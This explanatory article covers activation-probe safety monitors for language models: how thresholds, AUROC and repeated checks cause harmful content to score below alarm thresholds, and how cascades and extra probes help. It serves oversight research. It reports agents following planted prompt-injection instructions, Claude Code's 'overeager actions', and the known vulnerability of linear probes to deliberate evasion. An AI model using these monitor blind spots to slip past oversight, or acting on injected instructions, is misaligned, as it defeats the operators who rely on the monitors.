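# How a concept can stay active below an activation monitor's threshold, and whether graded scores or several probes help

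## What an activation monitor measures and what a threshold hides

An activation monitor checks a language model's internal state for one kind of content, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Most other safety filters check the model's input or output text. The monitor reduces the internal state to a single score and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind monitors of this type that Google has put into Gemini, its main language model.

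Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they add very little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer, and the monitor reuses them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about a millionth of the computation used by a medium-sized language model that reads the same conversation separately and performs about as well.

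An activation monitor can miss content that is present if the content's score falls below the threshold. Whether any method can recover the missed case depends on how far below the threshold it scored, which depends on what the score measures.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. An activation typically holds several thousand numbers, and some models have 30 layers or fewer while others have 80 or more (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. Their monitor used layer 31. Early layers tend to carry simple features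 of the text and later ones more abstract features, so monitors commonly use a layer somewhere in the middle.

Monitors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept shows up as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of all those numbers. Part of the evidence is that very simple classifiers work. Hazenoot and colleagues trained some on activations to recognise whether a sentence from a company report or news article concerned environmental, social or governance matters. The classifiers beat the model's own yes-or-no answer in all twelve pairings of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the activations held information that the model's answers did not express.

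A small classifier of this sort is a probe. The simplest kind, the linear probe, has one weight for each number in the activation. Write x for the activation, w for the list of weights and b for a constant:

score = w·x + b

The dot stands for multiplying each number in x by its own weight and adding up the results. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) defines the probe this way and then passes the result through a sigmoid, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of 6 becomes 0.998. Training adjusts w and b on examples labelled yes or no until the output is near 1 for the yes cases and near 0 for the no cases, without changing the language model. Each token in a text has its own activation, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the average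 or the maximum. This choice matters a good deal for long inputs like those the Gemini probes handle.

The sigmoid never changes the order of two cases, so a threshold of 2 on the raw score raises the same alarms as a threshold of 0.88 on the squeezed one, and either number can serve as the score. The squeezed number can be read as a probability only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that the concept is present in about 88% of the cases with an output of 0.88. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated. To select uncertain cases, they chose those nearest the median score rather than those nearest the nominal midpoint of 0.5.

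### One direction out of thousands

Moving an activation changes its score only if part of the movement is along w. For example, if activations have just two numbers, w is (3, 4) and b is 0, then the activation (2, 1) has a score of 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. Adding (3, 4), a step of length 5 in the direction of w, gives (5, 5) and raises the score to 35. A step of the same length from (2, 1) in the direction (4, −3), which is perpendicular to w, gives (6, −2), and the score stays at 18 − 8 = 10.

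Adding any vector v with w·v = 0 to the activation leaves the score unchanged, however large v is. An activation of 8,192 numbers has 8,191 independent directions of this kind, and only movement along the one remaining direction, w, changes the score. More complex probes use several directions or a curved boundary, but they also output a single number.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives evidence that a probe's score and a model's output can depend on different components. The experiment traced which components fed each one, then removed them selectively. In all four settings, removing the components that mattered only for the output changed what the model generated every time, with hardly any effect on the score. Removing the components that mattered only for the score mostly did the reverse. Removing components is a crude intervention, and the score and the output may never separate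 so cleanly in ordinary use. Still, an operator can conclude from a low score only that there is little activity along w, and predicting what the model will do requires a further inference.

### Thresholds and error rates

The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful cases that do. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for these two rates at a fixed threshold.

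The scores for harmful and harmless cases nearly always overlap, so lowering the threshold flags more of both. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, explains the choice of threshold with a spam filter. The threshold should be high if losing a business email is worse than seeing some spam, and low if false alarms do little harm and misses do a lot.

Operators of a busy chatbot have reason to set a monitor's threshold high, because harmful messages are rare and false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75% screens a million messages. It raises about 750 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. At an FPR of 5%, it would raise almost 50,000 false alarms.

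A monitor's false positive rate at a given threshold depends on the messages used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, leaving out those with a toxicity flag, and set each monitor's threshold at the score that 1% of the messages exceeded. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Raising the thresholds to bring that rate down to 1% increased the number of test requests that at least one monitor let through from 162 to 270 out of 344.

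Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024), a review of the same statistics in medicine, also describes the AUROC as the TPR averaged over every possible FPR.

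That average makes monitors look better than they are in use. It gives the TPR at an FPR of 60% the same weight as the TPR at 1%, although nobody could run a chatbot that raised alarms on most of its harmless traffic. A monitor held to a 1% FPR uses only the leftmost hundredth of the curve. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that operators deploy a score with a threshold, whereas the AUROC is calculated without choosing one.

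### Two curves and one line

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful cases follow a normal curve with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A monitor with a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless cases. It flags about 75% of harmful cases, because their mean is 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold.

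The AUROC is the chance that a random harmful score exceeds a random harmless one. The harmful score minus the harmless one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so that chance is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If the harmful mean falls from 3 to 2 and everything else stays the same, the TPR at the same threshold drops from 75% to about 37%. The AUROC drops only to 0.92, which most readers would still take as a sign of a good monitor. Real probes show the same combination of high AUROC and low TPR. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test data, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%.

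The operator in the example can recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold to about 1.64, which raises the TPR to about 64% and the FPR to 5%. Restoring the TPR to 75% requires a threshold of 1.33, which raises the FPR to about 9%.

If the harmful mean falls to 0, the curves for harmful and harmless cases coincide, and lowering the threshold doesn't help. At the 5% threshold, the monitor catches 5% of harmful cases, the same share it would catch by flagging 5% of all cases at random. To catch 75% of harmful cases, it would have to flag 75% of all cases.

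| Mean score of harmful cases | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 26% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 5% |

### Near misses and benign-range misses

A near miss is a harmful case that scores below the threshold but above most harmless cases. When the harmful mean is 2, most failures are near misses. The monitor misses 63% of harmful cases at the 1% threshold, but only about 2% of harmful cases score below the average harmless one. A benign-range miss is a harmful case whose score is typical of harmless cases. When the harmful mean is 0, nearly every failure is a benign-range miss, because the scores don't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

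There is no sharp border between the two. A missed case that scores 1.0 is above 84% of harmless cases, and people could disagree about how to classify it. The FPR needed to catch a case is more useful than a label. To catch a case that scores 2.0, the operator must accept an FPR of a little over 2%. That rises to about 16% for a score of 1.0 and 50% for a score of 0. How high an FPR is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm.

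Recall at a single threshold does not distinguish these failures. Suppose one monitor's scores for harmful cases all have mean 2, while a second monitor's harmful cases fall into two equal groups, one with mean 3 and the other with mean 0. At an FPR of 1%, the two monitors look almost identical, with TPRs of 37% and 38%. Lowering both thresholds to an FPR of 5% raises the first monitor's TPR to 64% but the second's to only 48%, because half of the second monitor's harmful cases score like harmless ones and are flagged at the same rate.

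The AUROC does separate this pair, at 0.92 against 0.74, but it is an average and does not show which cases the monitor missed. That requires comparing the missed cases' scores with those of harmless cases. It also requires knowing that the concept was present, which the score cannot establish. In tests of monitors, a person or another model provides this information by labeling each case.

In a near miss, the activation has moved part of the way along w. A benign-range miss can happen in two ways, which can't be told apart by the score. The activation may have changed in directions perpendicular to w, in which case the layer contains the information but this probe doesn't detect it. Or the layer may carry no usable information about the concept, in which case no probe on that layer will help.

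Scores can drop without anyone trying to evade the probe, for example when the wording is unlike anything in its training data. McKenzie and colleagues also list as a limitation that linear probes are known to be vulnerable to deliberate evasion, which makes it risky to base a critical decision on a single probe.

### Three things called graded

If some misses score just below the threshold, a monitor could use the size of the score as well as whether it crosses the threshold. People call this a graded approach, but they also describe concepts and scores as graded, and neither a graded concept nor a graded score guarantees a graded response.

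A conversation can be more or less dangerous, whereas a file either contains a certain password or does not. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, includes one by Chris Olah on how a model might represent degree. Under Olah's definition of a linear representation, a feature's vector grows longer but keeps its direction as the feature becomes more intense. Olah also suggests that a linear function could recover the intensity, with some noise, but is not confident that this belongs in the definition. If a linear function can do this for a given concept, a linear score is a natural measure of its degree.

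A probe's score, w·x + b, varies continuously whether or not the concept has degrees, even when every training label was yes or no. Such labels train the probe to separate two groups, so a score of 4 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much of the concept as a score of 2. A mild case in familiar words may well score higher than a severe one in unfamiliar words.

Some probe scores still track how much of a text is about a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built artificial ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and checked whether the score of a probe trained on yes-or-no labels rose with that count. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly. The correlation ran from 0.82 to 0.93 for probes that averaged activations over all tokens, and from 0.61 to 0.89 for the versions chosen because they were best at the yes-or-no task, so the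 better classifiers often tracked the count less well. The number of sentences about a topic is only one kind of degree. The dataset has no human ratings of how strongly a text expresses a topic, and Hazenoot and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

Binary monitoring either raises an alarm or does not, however fine-grained the underlying score is. Graded monitoring uses the size of the score to choose among several responses. For example, the Gemini work of Kramár and colleagues uses two thresholds. The system allows cases with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model that uses more compute. This is a cascade, in which one monitor passes selected cases to another that needs more compute. Cascades suit yes-or-no concepts as well as those that come in degrees. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a much higher false positive rate is acceptable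 when an alarm only triggers further analysis and does not affect users. They suggest that their own probes could serve as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%.

In the example with a harmful mean of 2, suppose the monitor keeps its alarm threshold at 2.33 and sends every case scoring between 1.64 and 2.33 to a second check. That band holds about 27% of the harmful cases and 4% of the harmless ones, so sending it on is worthwhile if the second check is reasonably accurate. With a harmful mean of 0, the band holds 4% of each, so the first monitor does nothing to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

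For benign-range misses, a second probe looks more promising, because a change perpendicular to one probe's weights can lie along another's. But two probes trained on the same labels at the same layer may learn nearly the same direction and miss the same cases. Extra probes also add false alarms. If two independent probes each have an FPR of 1% and either can raise an alarm, the pair has an FPR of about 2%. An ensemble instead combines the scores of several monitors into one decision, and Anthropic's classifiers do something similar with a probe and a second model.

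When a monitor misses cases, the first question is whether they scored high enough for graded monitoring to catch them without too many false alarms. If they did not, the next question is whether another probe would have given them scores that stood out.

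## The high-stakes probe: a graded concept trained as a yes-or-no label

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which a model's answer or action could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice is a typical example. Many such requests are innocent, but the monitor is meant to catch them, so high-stakes interactions, rather than harmful ones, count as positives in its TPR and FPR.

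Stakes come in degrees, and the labels for this experiment began as ratings from 1 to 10. The team turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels and discarded the cases in the middle, so the experiment measures how well a probe separates the two ends of the scale, but not what a score between them means.

### How the team built the data

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the training data. It produced pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kind of people. In one pair about the environment, a teacher and students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, with instructions to keep the two messages as similar as the situations allowed. The finished set has about 8,000 messages, which vary in language, length,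 tone and style.

GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 10. The team dropped messages with stakes rated 4 to 7 or confidence rated below 8. They labeled the remaining messages "low-stakes" if the stakes were rated 1 to 3 and "high-stakes" if they were rated 8 to 10. They also removed messages that relied on giveaway words such as "crisis" or "minimal".

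The test data came from six existing collections: conversations with harmful requests, examples of AI systems using software tools, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o rated these too. The team again removed cases with middle ratings or low confidence, then balanced each collection so that half the cases were high-stakes.

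To check GPT-4o's labels, members of the team rated 20 cases from each collection. When they split the ratings into high and low, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. On the ten-point scale, a person's rating differed from GPT-4o's by 1.57 points on average. A gap of that size rarely changes the high or low label of a case that deserves a 2 or a 9, but it can easily change the label of a 5. Removing cases with middle ratings therefore gives the probe much cleaner labels.

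### What removing the middle does

With the middle ratings removed, no training example determines how the probe should score a message rated 5. A message with moderate stakes might produce an activation halfway between the low-stakes and high-stakes groups and get a middling score, but it might just as well score like one of the extremes.

The tests can't answer this question because they contain almost no messages with moderate stakes. Their middling scores nearly always come from clearly high-stakes or clearly low-stakes messages that were hard for the probe to classify. In live traffic, the same score could also come from a message with moderate stakes, and an operator couldn't tell which it was.

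Leaving out the middle cases also makes an evaluation easier. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) measured it for coronavirus antibody tests by comparing each test with a laboratory measure of how strongly a person's blood neutralised the virus. Dropping the 241 of 856 people with intermediate values raised one test's TPR from 85% to 96% and another's from 89% to 98%. The best test's TPR rose by only 2 points, and the FPRs hardly changed. The effect's size will differ for language models, but the high-stakes probe's error rates are probably lower than they would be on unfiltered traffic.

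The antibody study also found that the best yes-or-no tests were not the best measures of degree. Among people who were positive on every test, the most accurate test's results correlated at 0.53 with neutralising strength, while a less accurate test's results correlated at 0.65. Hazenoot and colleagues' probes for company reports showed a similar pattern.

A probe trained only on extremes can still place intermediate cases correctly. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions from cancer patients, which oncologists graded 0, 1 or 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. The probes read the output of an embedding model, which turns a text into one vector for use in search. For each concept, the team found a direction by comparing questions graded 2 with those graded 0, and used those graded 1 only to set the thresholds between grades.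 The test questions included all three grades.

The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with a larger penalty for differing by two grades than by one. On 90 real questions, the probe's agreement with the oncologists' grades was 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency. The two oncologists' agreement with each other was 0.78 and 0.96. For topic sensitivity, a single direction reached only 0.49, because the probe had mostly learned to tell clinical questions from administrative ones. A test with only grades 0 and 2 might well have hidden that failure, since a question about where to go for screening is easy to tell from one about dying. McKenzie and colleagues' design could miss the same kind of failure.

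### Calibration

To check calibration, McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe's outputs with GPT-4o's ratings on each test collection. The probe consistently underestimated the stakes. Calibration was worst for the mental health posts and the doctor-patient conversations, although the doctor-patient collection has only 86 test cases, too few for a reliable curve. Most of the language models they tested as monitors were also poorly calibrated.

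In an online summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues argue that the probe's low scores need not matter for filtering, but that decisions affecting users would require a correction. A filter can work with the order of the scores alone, and an operator can lower the threshold to compensate. But someone who sets the threshold at 0.5, expecting that score to mean a 50% chance that a case is high-stakes, will miss more high-stakes cases than intended.

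The usual correction, Platt scaling, fits a new sigmoid to the scores using labelled cases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tried it on probes that judge whether medical statements are correct. It reduced the average gap between the probability a probe gave and the actual frequency from 0.34 to 0.135, well above the 0.05 that researchers conventionally accept. For one language model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the statement's style of language, so a correction fitted to one kind of text may fail on another.

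The high-stakes score would not measure degree even if the probe were perfectly calibrated. If a well-calibrated probe gives 1,000 cases a score of 0.5, about 500 of them are high-stakes. Because the middle ratings were removed, those 500 are rated 8 to 10, the other 500 or so are rated 1 to 3, and none have moderate stakes.

### Wording and context

Some score changes had nothing to do with the stakes. In one of the team's handwritten examples, a person collects a food delivery through an emergency exit and asks whether that was wrong. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but not after the team deleted the word "emergency". Changes in tone or surrounding text could also lower the scores of messages that remained high-stakes.

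Řeháček and colleagues found that changing the medical urgency of a question moved their probes' scores 3.7 times as far as rewording the question without changing its urgency. Rewording alone therefore moved the scores over a quarter as far as a change in urgency did, which is enough to move a case across a nearby threshold.

A probe may learn the form of a text instead of the intended concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a language model was being tested or in real use. A probe trained in the standard way flagged real-use prompts that were laid out like a benchmark and missed tests written in casual language. Training on pairs that separated layout from purpose fixed this. McKenzie and colleagues used matched pairs of messages for a similar reason, but the pairs did not remove the influence of individual words.

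Other misses arose because the text gave little sign of the stakes. A request for a stock price looks routine, but it is high-stakes if a trading company relies on the answer in real time. Many of the misses in the collection on software tools were cases like this. If nothing in the conversation indicates how people will use the language model's answer, a second probe on the same activations can't detect the stakes either.

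Many of the other misses seem easier to fix. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of text being monitored raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. The language model and the layer stayed the same, so the activations must already have held information that the original probe did not use. In these cases, changing the probe's direction helps, but interpreting the old score more carefully might not.

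### What a higher false-positive rate buys

The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916 across the six test collections, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic messages like those in its training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversation, caught about 55% but used far more compute. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users.

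When alarms only trigger further review and an FPR of 20% to 40% is acceptable, the threshold can be lowered to catch more cases. The two-curve example with a harmful mean of 2 gives a rough idea of the gain, because its AUROC is close to the probe's. Its TPR rises from 37% at an FPR of 1% to 88% at 20% and 96% at 40%, so most of the cases missed at the strict threshold would reach a second check.

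Out of a million mostly harmless messages, the second monitor has to review 200,000 to 400,000, which is 60% to 80% fewer than if it reviewed them all. At the threshold for a 20% FPR, 12% of harmful cases score too low to reach the second monitor, so it cannot catch them however accurate it is.

Řeháček and colleagues' medical probe shows the same trade-off on a small sample of real questions. It put 24 of 28 emergencies in the top grade and the other four in the middle grade. An alarm for the top grade alone would have missed those four. Sending the middle grade for review as well caught all 28, but it also sent 19.5% of 133 harmless questions for review.

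### Routing cases near the median

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade that spends the larger model's time on the cases where the probe is least certain. The rule works as follows:

1. The probe scores every case, and the system ranks the cases by score.
2. The system selects a fixed share of cases closest to the median in rank. If the share is 20%, these are the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
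3. A larger language model gives each selected case a score of its own.
4. The final score for a selected case is the average of the two scores. Every other case keeps its probe score.

For example, a selected case with a probe score of 0.4 and a language-model score of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.65. Sending the cases with the highest or lowest probe scores to the larger model instead, or combining the scores in other ways, worked less consistently. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for the task, sending 40% of cases gave about the same mean AUROC as running that model on all of them. Adding a small Gemma model that performed worse than the probe also improved the results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

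This setup misses high-stakes cases that the probe scores very low, because they never reach the larger model. If the probe scores a case 0.05, its final score is 0.05, even if the larger model would have scored it 0.95. In the two-curve example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the middle 20% of cases score between about 0.6 and 1.4. About 8% of harmful cases score below that band and so never reach the larger model.

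The rule does far worse when harmful cases are rare. The median is then the score of a typical harmless case, close to 0 in the example, and the middle 20% of scores runs from about −0.25 to 0.25. Only 3% of harmful cases fall in that band. The larger model reviews almost only ordinary harmless messages, while the near misses score higher and go unreviewed. Sending it the top 20% of scores instead would give it 88% of the harmful cases. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend median routing for a deployed system, where a high-stakes score would be the reason to look further.

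Any rule that escalates uncertain cases depends on the first monitor being uncertain when it is wrong, and on the second not making the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined both conditions for language models that judge other models' answers. A judge called JEV keeps its verdict when its confidence is high and passes other cases to a stronger model, GPT-6. This works because JEV tends to have low confidence where it makes errors. But on one benchmark, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong, so escalating all 75 would have corrected only 60. Escalation also can't correct a wrong verdict given with high confidence, because the case is never passed on. A probe makes this kind of error when it scores a high-stakes input in the benign range.

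## Agent alarms: good ranking with missed detections at the threshold

A language model acts as an agent when it uses software tools over many steps, for example by reading email and then editing files. Its monitor has to raise an alarm before a harmful action takes effect, and each false alarm interrupts someone's task. Gao's audit, published in October 2026, examined how activation monitors perform under these conditions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases.

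In each of four settings, Gao trained monitors on one set of cases, set thresholds on a second and measured error rates on a third. Each threshold had to keep the false positive rate within a target of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. Gao also required in advance that a monitor catch at least 80% of positive cases at both targets, and none did.

### Results in four settings

One setting uses the high-stakes messages of McKenzie and colleagues. In another, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, will refuse a request before it starts its answer, so refusals are the positive cases. The other two settings involve agents. In AgentDojo, an agent does office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads (prompt injection). In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses business software in a web browser, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at its task.

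| Setting and monitor | AUROC | FPR / TPR at 5% target | FPR / TPR at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, activations and text | 0.96 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals, activations and text | 0.93 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, last-token probe | 0.80 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| AgentDojo, averaging probe | 0.92 (single attempts) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token probe | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

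At the 5% target, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised the TPR from 38% to 64% for high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for refusals. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the TPR on the rest was almost as high, at 71%. Gao does not argue that activation monitors fail in general.

Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied agents that repaired faults in a simulated computer network, where the same command can help or do damage depending on the network's state. Here too, monitors that used the models' internal signals had 28% to 38% fewer misses than one limited to readily observable information.

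### The AgentDojo test

The agent in this test ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The monitors took their reading when the model first had to choose an action after receiving the planted instruction. They used that reading to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal in the rest of the run.

The agent attempted each case ten times, with random variation between attempts. Gao counted a case as harmful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once, and as harmless if at least one attempt ended safely. For each group, Gao used the case's highest score among the attempts with that outcome. Of the 82 cases with usable readings, 38 counted as harmful and 75 as harmless, including 31 that counted as both.

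This overlap limits what any probe could have achieved. In 31 of the 38 harmful cases, the agent also had at least one safe attempt, so the outcome depended partly on randomness in text generation. Some of that randomness came after the probe's reading, and a probe cannot detect an outcome that is not yet determined.

The probe with the AUROC of 0.92 averaged activations over the whole request. It caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% target and four at the 10% target, with no false alarms at either. Its AUROC was measured on single attempts and its TPR on whole cases, which partly explains the gap between them. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 for whole cases and caught two of the 38 at the 5% target.

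At the 10% target, the last-token probe caught 20 harmful cases but flagged 14 of the 75 harmless ones, an FPR of 18.7%. The text-only monitor and the one that combined text with activations each flagged 15, or 20.0%. Gao calculated that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2%. Harmless cases evidently scored higher in the test than in the data used to set the threshold. A model update can cause a similar mismatch, but here the model stayed the same.

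Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 harmful cases. It had only 38, so Gao labels the result as insufficiently supported. The small sample matters more than the shortfall of two. A monitor that catches 8% of such cases would miss all 38 about one time in 25, so the averaging probe's true TPR could be several percent, which would still be very low.

Both agent tests also used one layer of a single model, and the AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack. Gao did not choose the settings as a representative sample, so the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail. The ten-attempt rule is a stress test for systems that retry a task, so it doesn't describe a single run or a system that stops at the first alarm.

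### Why good ranking can give no detections

A strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which have little effect on the AUROC. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless cases score below 1, the other two score 9 and 10, and every harmful case scores 5. Each harmful case outranks 98 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. If the operator sets the threshold at the second-highest harmless score, 9, the monitor misses every harmful case. It would catch them all if the threshold were the fifth-highest harmless score, which is below 1.

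Gao's 5% threshold for AgentDojo was the second-highest score among the 100 available harmless cases, and the 10% threshold was the fifth-highest. The last-token probe made two detections at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold.

Training a monitor for a higher AUROC can make its alarms worse. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only in the part of the curve where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% target reduced the TPR from 72% to 57%.

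A high AUROC can also come from an easy comparison. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a probe for planted instructions in agents that operate a computer. The probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but when the comparison was with scrambled content, the AUROC fell to 0.489, about the same as guessing. The probe had apparently learned to recognise unusual content, whether or not it contained a usable instruction.

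### False alarms over repeated checks

A monitor may check an agent before every action, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the task. If each check on a harmless task has a false-alarm rate of p, and the checks are independent, the chance that all n of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 5%, this is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, because they cover much of the same text. The rate over ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never coincide. An operator who knows only the rate for a single check can't tell where in that range the monitor's rate will fall.

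To hold the false-positive rate over ten independent checks at 5%, the operator must cut the per-check rate to about 0.5%. In the two-curve example with a harmful mean of 2, this raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.57 and lowers the TPR of a single check from 64% to 29%. The monitor may well still catch a run with signs of harm at every step, because that run has ten chances to trigger an alarm, but the chance of catching a run with one harmful step is little more than 29%.

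Gao's data show a similar pattern at the 5% target. When Gao rescored the AgentDojo cases using only the first attempt, the text-only monitor caught 36% of the harmful ones. It caught 19% with three attempts per case, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The samples are small, and adding attempts also changes which cases count as harmful, so the higher threshold may not explain the whole decline.

Operators of deployed agents face the same pressure to limit false alarms. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sends every tool call through a classifier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This system is not an activation monitor. In Anthropic's tests, as reproduced on the website gu-log (2026), its first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and the full system flagged 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real examples of overeager actions, compared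 with a miss rate of 6.6% for the first stage alone. Even at 0.4% per call, a harmless session of 100 independent calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

One remedy is to set the threshold using whole runs. *E-valuator* (2025) records the highest score in each successful run and chooses a threshold that few of those maximums exceed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, likewise count a sequence as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold. This accounts for any dependence between checks without the operator having to estimate it. The threshold is still higher than one set for a single check, so the extra misses remain.

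*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on text records of agents' runs. The target was for 10% of successful runs to trigger an alarm, and between about 7% and 13% did in the test. This is much closer to the target than Gao's monitors came on AgentDojo. Gao also used the highest score in each case, so setting thresholds on whole runs evidently can't correct for a change in the kind of cases.

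### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

If a whole run or task counts as one case, an operator has far fewer cases to set a threshold with. Suppose the operator has scores from m independent harmless cases and wants an FPR of at most α. The strictest threshold those scores can supply is the highest of them, and even that may be too low to keep the FPR within α.

1. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed.
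2. A single harmless case scores t or less with probability 1 − α, so all m do so with probability (1 − α)^m.
3. If they do, the highest score is no higher than t, and a threshold placed there may let through too many false alarms.
4. To limit this risk to δ, the operator needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ.
5. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the required number:

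m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the operator needs 29 harmless cases for an FPR of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. For small rates, the number is roughly 3/α, so an FPR of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived this requirement for classifiers in general. They also simulated the common practice of choosing a threshold that gives an FPR of 5% on the available data. The true FPR exceeded 5% in about half of the 1,000 simulated datasets.

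ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few for either target, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor abstained. Raising no alarms would give it an FPR of zero, but Gao does not report that as a success. More readings from the same tasks would not have helped. The 2,237 readings in the test data came from many runs of the same few tasks and included only 28 independent harmless cases.

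With 59 harmless cases, an operator can set a 5% threshold, but the monitor may still catch very little. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) makes a similar point about its own error checks, which also depend on how well the scores separate the two groups. A small set also makes the threshold stricter than the operator intended. New harmless cases exceed the highest of 59 scores only about once in 60 on average, so an operator willing to accept an FPR of 5% typically gets less than 2%, and the monitor misses more.

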